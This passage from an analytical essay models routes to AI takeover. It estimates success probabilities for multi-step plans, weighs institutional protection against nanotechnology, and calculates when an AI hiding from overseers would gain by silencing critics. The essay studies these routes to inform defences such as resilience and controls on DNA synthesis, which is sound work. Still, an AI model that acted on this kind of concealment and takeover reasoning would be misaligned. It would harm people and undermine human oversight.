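*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a book chapter by Sotala, takes the disjunctive approach and considers many ways things could go wrong. Its scenarios differ in how large an advantage an AI has over humans, when it might turn against them, how it might gain autonomy, and how many AIs there are. Some involve systems well short of superintelligence that might be dangerous because of one crucial ability.

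An AI's success on one route would raise its chances on another. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage, one of which is that people gradually hand over control. An AI that had become powerful this way might then find a way to suddenly become far more powerful.

Routes may also share steps. Nearly all of them require an AI to want power, hide this from its developers, and keep enough computers running. If one of these steps fails, every route that needs it fails too. The table shows how shared steps affect the ten routes above, still with five steps each and a 60% chance of success per step.

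| Steps that all ten routes share | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| One | 45% |
| Two | 33% |
| Three | 21% |
| Four | 13% |
| All five | 8% |

This gives defenders a reason to concentrate on the steps the routes share. Closing one of the ten routes completely would lower the total only from 55% to 52%, while halving the chance of one shared step would halve the chance of each route.

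An AI might also get only one or two tries. Suppose it attempts the ten routes one after another, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting people who then stop it permanently. If the routes share no steps, its chance of success falls from 55% to 14%.

The steps within a route are also linked, which can make a long story more likely than it looks. The 60% might reflect uncertainty about how capable the AI will be. Perhaps there is an even chance that it is very capable and succeeds at 90% of steps, or that it is less capable and succeeds at 30%. The average is still 60%, but a five-step plan now works about 30% of the time instead of 8%, because a system that can do one step can probably do the others. Having ten such routes raises the chance that at least one works only to 51%. If most of the uncertainty about takeover comes from not knowing how capable AI will become, finding out how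 capable it will be matters more than thinking of more routes.

Adding up routes that lead to different results is also a mistake. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. This is a lower standard than a decisive strategic advantage, because an AI that acted too early might kill hundreds of millions of people and still lose.

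Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* has a similar limit. It supposes that self-improvement soon stops, that nanotechnology can't do more than biology already does, and that no AI can manipulate people better than the best con artist. It argues that an AI could still be very dangerous because of its speed, memory and planning. But its AI's goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable, which is easier than taking control of it. The essay is therefore better evidence that a catastrophe doesn't require nanotechnology than that a takeover doesn't.

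Any list of routes may be too short. Nintil discusses the example of people in the tenth century, who wouldn't have thought of air conditioning if asked how to cool a room. A superintelligence might likewise find a route that nobody has imagined. Nintil accepts that its detailed plans would be strange to us, but thinks we know enough physics to guess the main steps. The AI would probably start by dealing with people, through hacking, bribery and impersonation, and would later need to give people orders and perhaps build robots.

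### Bostrom's comparison

One objection is that a fast-improving AI would have a better option than the institutional route, even if that route might work. Bostrom makes a similar point in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, writing that political and financial methods may be "unnecessarily slow". An AI that built its own infrastructure could use manipulators that work at molecular speed, while political methods are limited by the speed of human minds and bodies.

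Small machines work much faster than human institutions. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside nerve cells and takes up to 200 steps a second.

But Bostrom is comparing institutions with molecular machines that the AI already has. A fair comparison would include the time it takes to develop the machines. If an AI needed four years of experiments to build machines that could win in a month, that route would be slower than a political plan that took three years.

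He also doubts that automation makes much difference in the end. He lists drones, automated laboratories, electronic payments and decision-support software as things an AI might take over at digital speed, but writes that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and that one compliant human helper would probably be enough for it to finish its preparations. If he is right, the rival view is wrong to emphasise how much of the economy runs on software.

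Yet in the five-step scenario the AI relies on a person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into mixing the proteins it has ordered. Paying requires a bank or something similar, and blackmail is a form of targeted pressure. The version with the most advanced technology therefore uses the institutional route too, though only briefly and on a very small scale.

### Thinking fast and building fast

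Whether an AI could do without institutions depends on how fast it thinks, how fast it can build things, and how soon it stops needing human workers.

Very fast thought is the most plausible of these. Sandberg (2018) finds in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that today's computers are far from the physical limits on processing speed. For an AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, waiting 30 days for a court hearing would be like waiting 820 years, and waiting ten hours for algae to double would be like waiting 11 years. Laboratories would therefore frustrate such an AI too, which weakens the case for avoiding courts because they are slow.

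The AI could write to 10,000 officials at once, or run many experiments, and think about something else until the replies or results came in. A long wait may not hurt a patient system either. Bostrom says that a patient power without opponents could go slowly and look carefully before each step. An AI would hurry mainly because people or rival AIs might stop it.

Fast building is much less certain than fast improvement in AI. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, find it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it does all AI research, but they are less sure about the technologies people often predict will follow. Ajeya Cotra, for example, expects a fast-evolving population of AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Denain and Ho complain that many people have studied how good the AIs might be,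 but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult such things are to build.

They suggest asking what a billion AIs could do if each were only as good as the best human experts. If these AIs could build molecular machines within a few years, more intelligent AIs surely could too. If they probably couldn't, the argument would have to rely on abilities that no human has, which people could discuss directly.

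Denain and Ho know of only one public study of this kind. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that it could double in weeks. The design needs no molecular machinery, which suggests that ordinary technology might eventually grow fast enough for an AI that aims to act quickly. But it does need many robots, and an AI that had only just become superintelligent would have few.

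A critic of takeover scenarios gives the less encouraging example of the F-35 fighter, which took about 15 years to get from initial design to production at scale. Some of that time presumably went on budgets and politics, which an AI with its own factories could avoid. But testing, tooling and arranging suppliers also took time, and better planning would shorten these stages without removing them.

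An intelligence explosion that runs on existing chips makes an AI think better and faster, but it doesn't give the AI a factory. The objection that a fast system wouldn't need institutions rests on the assumption that it would also be fast at building.

Both sides agree that an AI would need human workers at first. One reader of *For FAI* wrote that an AI needs people as its manipulators until it has its own. In the nanotechnology scenario, it might need a helper, some laboratory staff and the people who run its data centre for weeks or months, while with ordinary robots it could need millions of people for years. The more people an AI needs, and the longer it needs them, the more it matters what governments, companies and banks allow it to do.

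### What speed is worth

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an AI needs *T* months to build whatever will make it safe from human opposition. People might discover and stop it at any time, at a constant rate of *r* per month. Its chance of finishing is

e^(−rT)

Suppose *r* is 0.05, roughly a 5% risk each month, and institutions halve this rate by protecting the AI. Perhaps a respectable company owns its computers, regulators rely on its advice, and officials are slow to believe its critics.

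| Time needed | Chance of finishing without protection | Chance of finishing with protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | 98% |
| 12 months | 55% | 74% |
| 25 months | 29% | 54% |
| 36 months | 17% | 41% |
| 120 months | 0.2% | 5% |

The critics are right about an AI that needs a month, because it will probably succeed without protection, which adds only two or three percentage points to its chance. For an AI that needs three years, protection more than doubles the chance of success. For one that needs ten years, protection multiplies the chance by 20, but the AI will still almost certainly fail unless it can reduce the risk much further.

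The 25-month row is relevant to nanotechnology because an AI might need two years of experiments before it could build its molecular machines in a month. People could stop it at any point in those two years, so it would benefit from protection almost as much as an AI building ordinary factories.

Getting protection may itself be dangerous. Suppose the AI would have to silence a dozen critics, and one exposed attempt would end its plans. The one-month builder has so little to gain that it should not accept more than about a 2.5% risk of exposure, while the 36-month builder could accept up to 59%. If the AI could hide each attempt with only 90% probability, as in the earlier example, the total risk of exposure would be 72%, which is too high for either builder. If it could hide each attempt with 99% probability, the total risk would be 11%. The slow builder would then raise its overall chance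 of success from 17% to 36%, while the fast one would lower its chance from 95% to 86%. So an AI that could build quickly would have a good reason to leave its critics alone, and a slow one would have a reason to act against them only if it could do so very discreetly.

The rate would not stay constant. New mines and power stations would make an AI that builds slowly more conspicuous every year, but people might also depend on it more and so be less willing to stop it. In the gradual accounts of lost control, this dependence lets the AI survive a slow process.

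### Do organisations set the pace?

Some critics doubt that even very capable AI would transform society quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than the speed of AI progress will. They call the view that a superintelligence would overcome these limits "technological determinism", and say that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics hold it. Kapoor and Narayanan set out an earlier version of their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

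Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. But they want researchers to ask how testing could become faster.

Clinical trials are slow partly because of rules and partly because bodies take time to respond. An AI that ignored the law could skip regulatory approval, but it would still have to wait to see what a new molecule did in a living thing. The argument about organisations is therefore strongest against accounts in which institutions willingly hand over their decisions, and weaker against an AI that secretly builds its own equipment, which would face mainly the physical delays.

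Reports from companies in late 2026 support the claim that organisations change slowly. Executives told Peck (2026, *AI's anti-change agents*) that businesses are spending billions on AI tools for their workers, but that most haven't worked out what to do next. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes companies that have adopted AI aggressively. In almost all of them, a few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive, finishing projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months. The companies as a whole have not seen similar gains, and the tiny teams have caused political infighting and confusion about how to coordinate everyone's work.

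These are executives' impressions, and a team's productivity is hard to measure. But if they are roughly right, the speed of an institutional route depends on what the AI needs from the institution. A ministry might take many years to reorganise around an AI's decisions, but an AI that needed only a registered company, a bank account and three busy employees could use existing institutions without changing them.

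Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If this gap lasts, AI could become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it could run a secret political campaign, where no program can check whether a lie is working. That would make the institutional route harder, and it might hinder nanotechnology nearly as much, since that would also require long, messy projects. But Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously, so they don't rule out a system that is good at both kinds of task.

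They want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, to become central to its defences. Nintil agrees that resilience deserves investment and suggests that it may be easier to achieve than making AI's goals safe. In the model above, resilience could mean that people notice and stop a hostile AI sooner. Doubling the rate at which they do so, to 0.1 a month, would cut the chance of success from 17% to 3% for a builder that needs 36 months, but only from 95% to 90% for one that needs a month. Slowing the work would be more effective against a fast builder. If controls on DNA synthesis and laboratory equipment added a year to a one-month project, its chance of success would fall to 52% even if people were no more vigilant.
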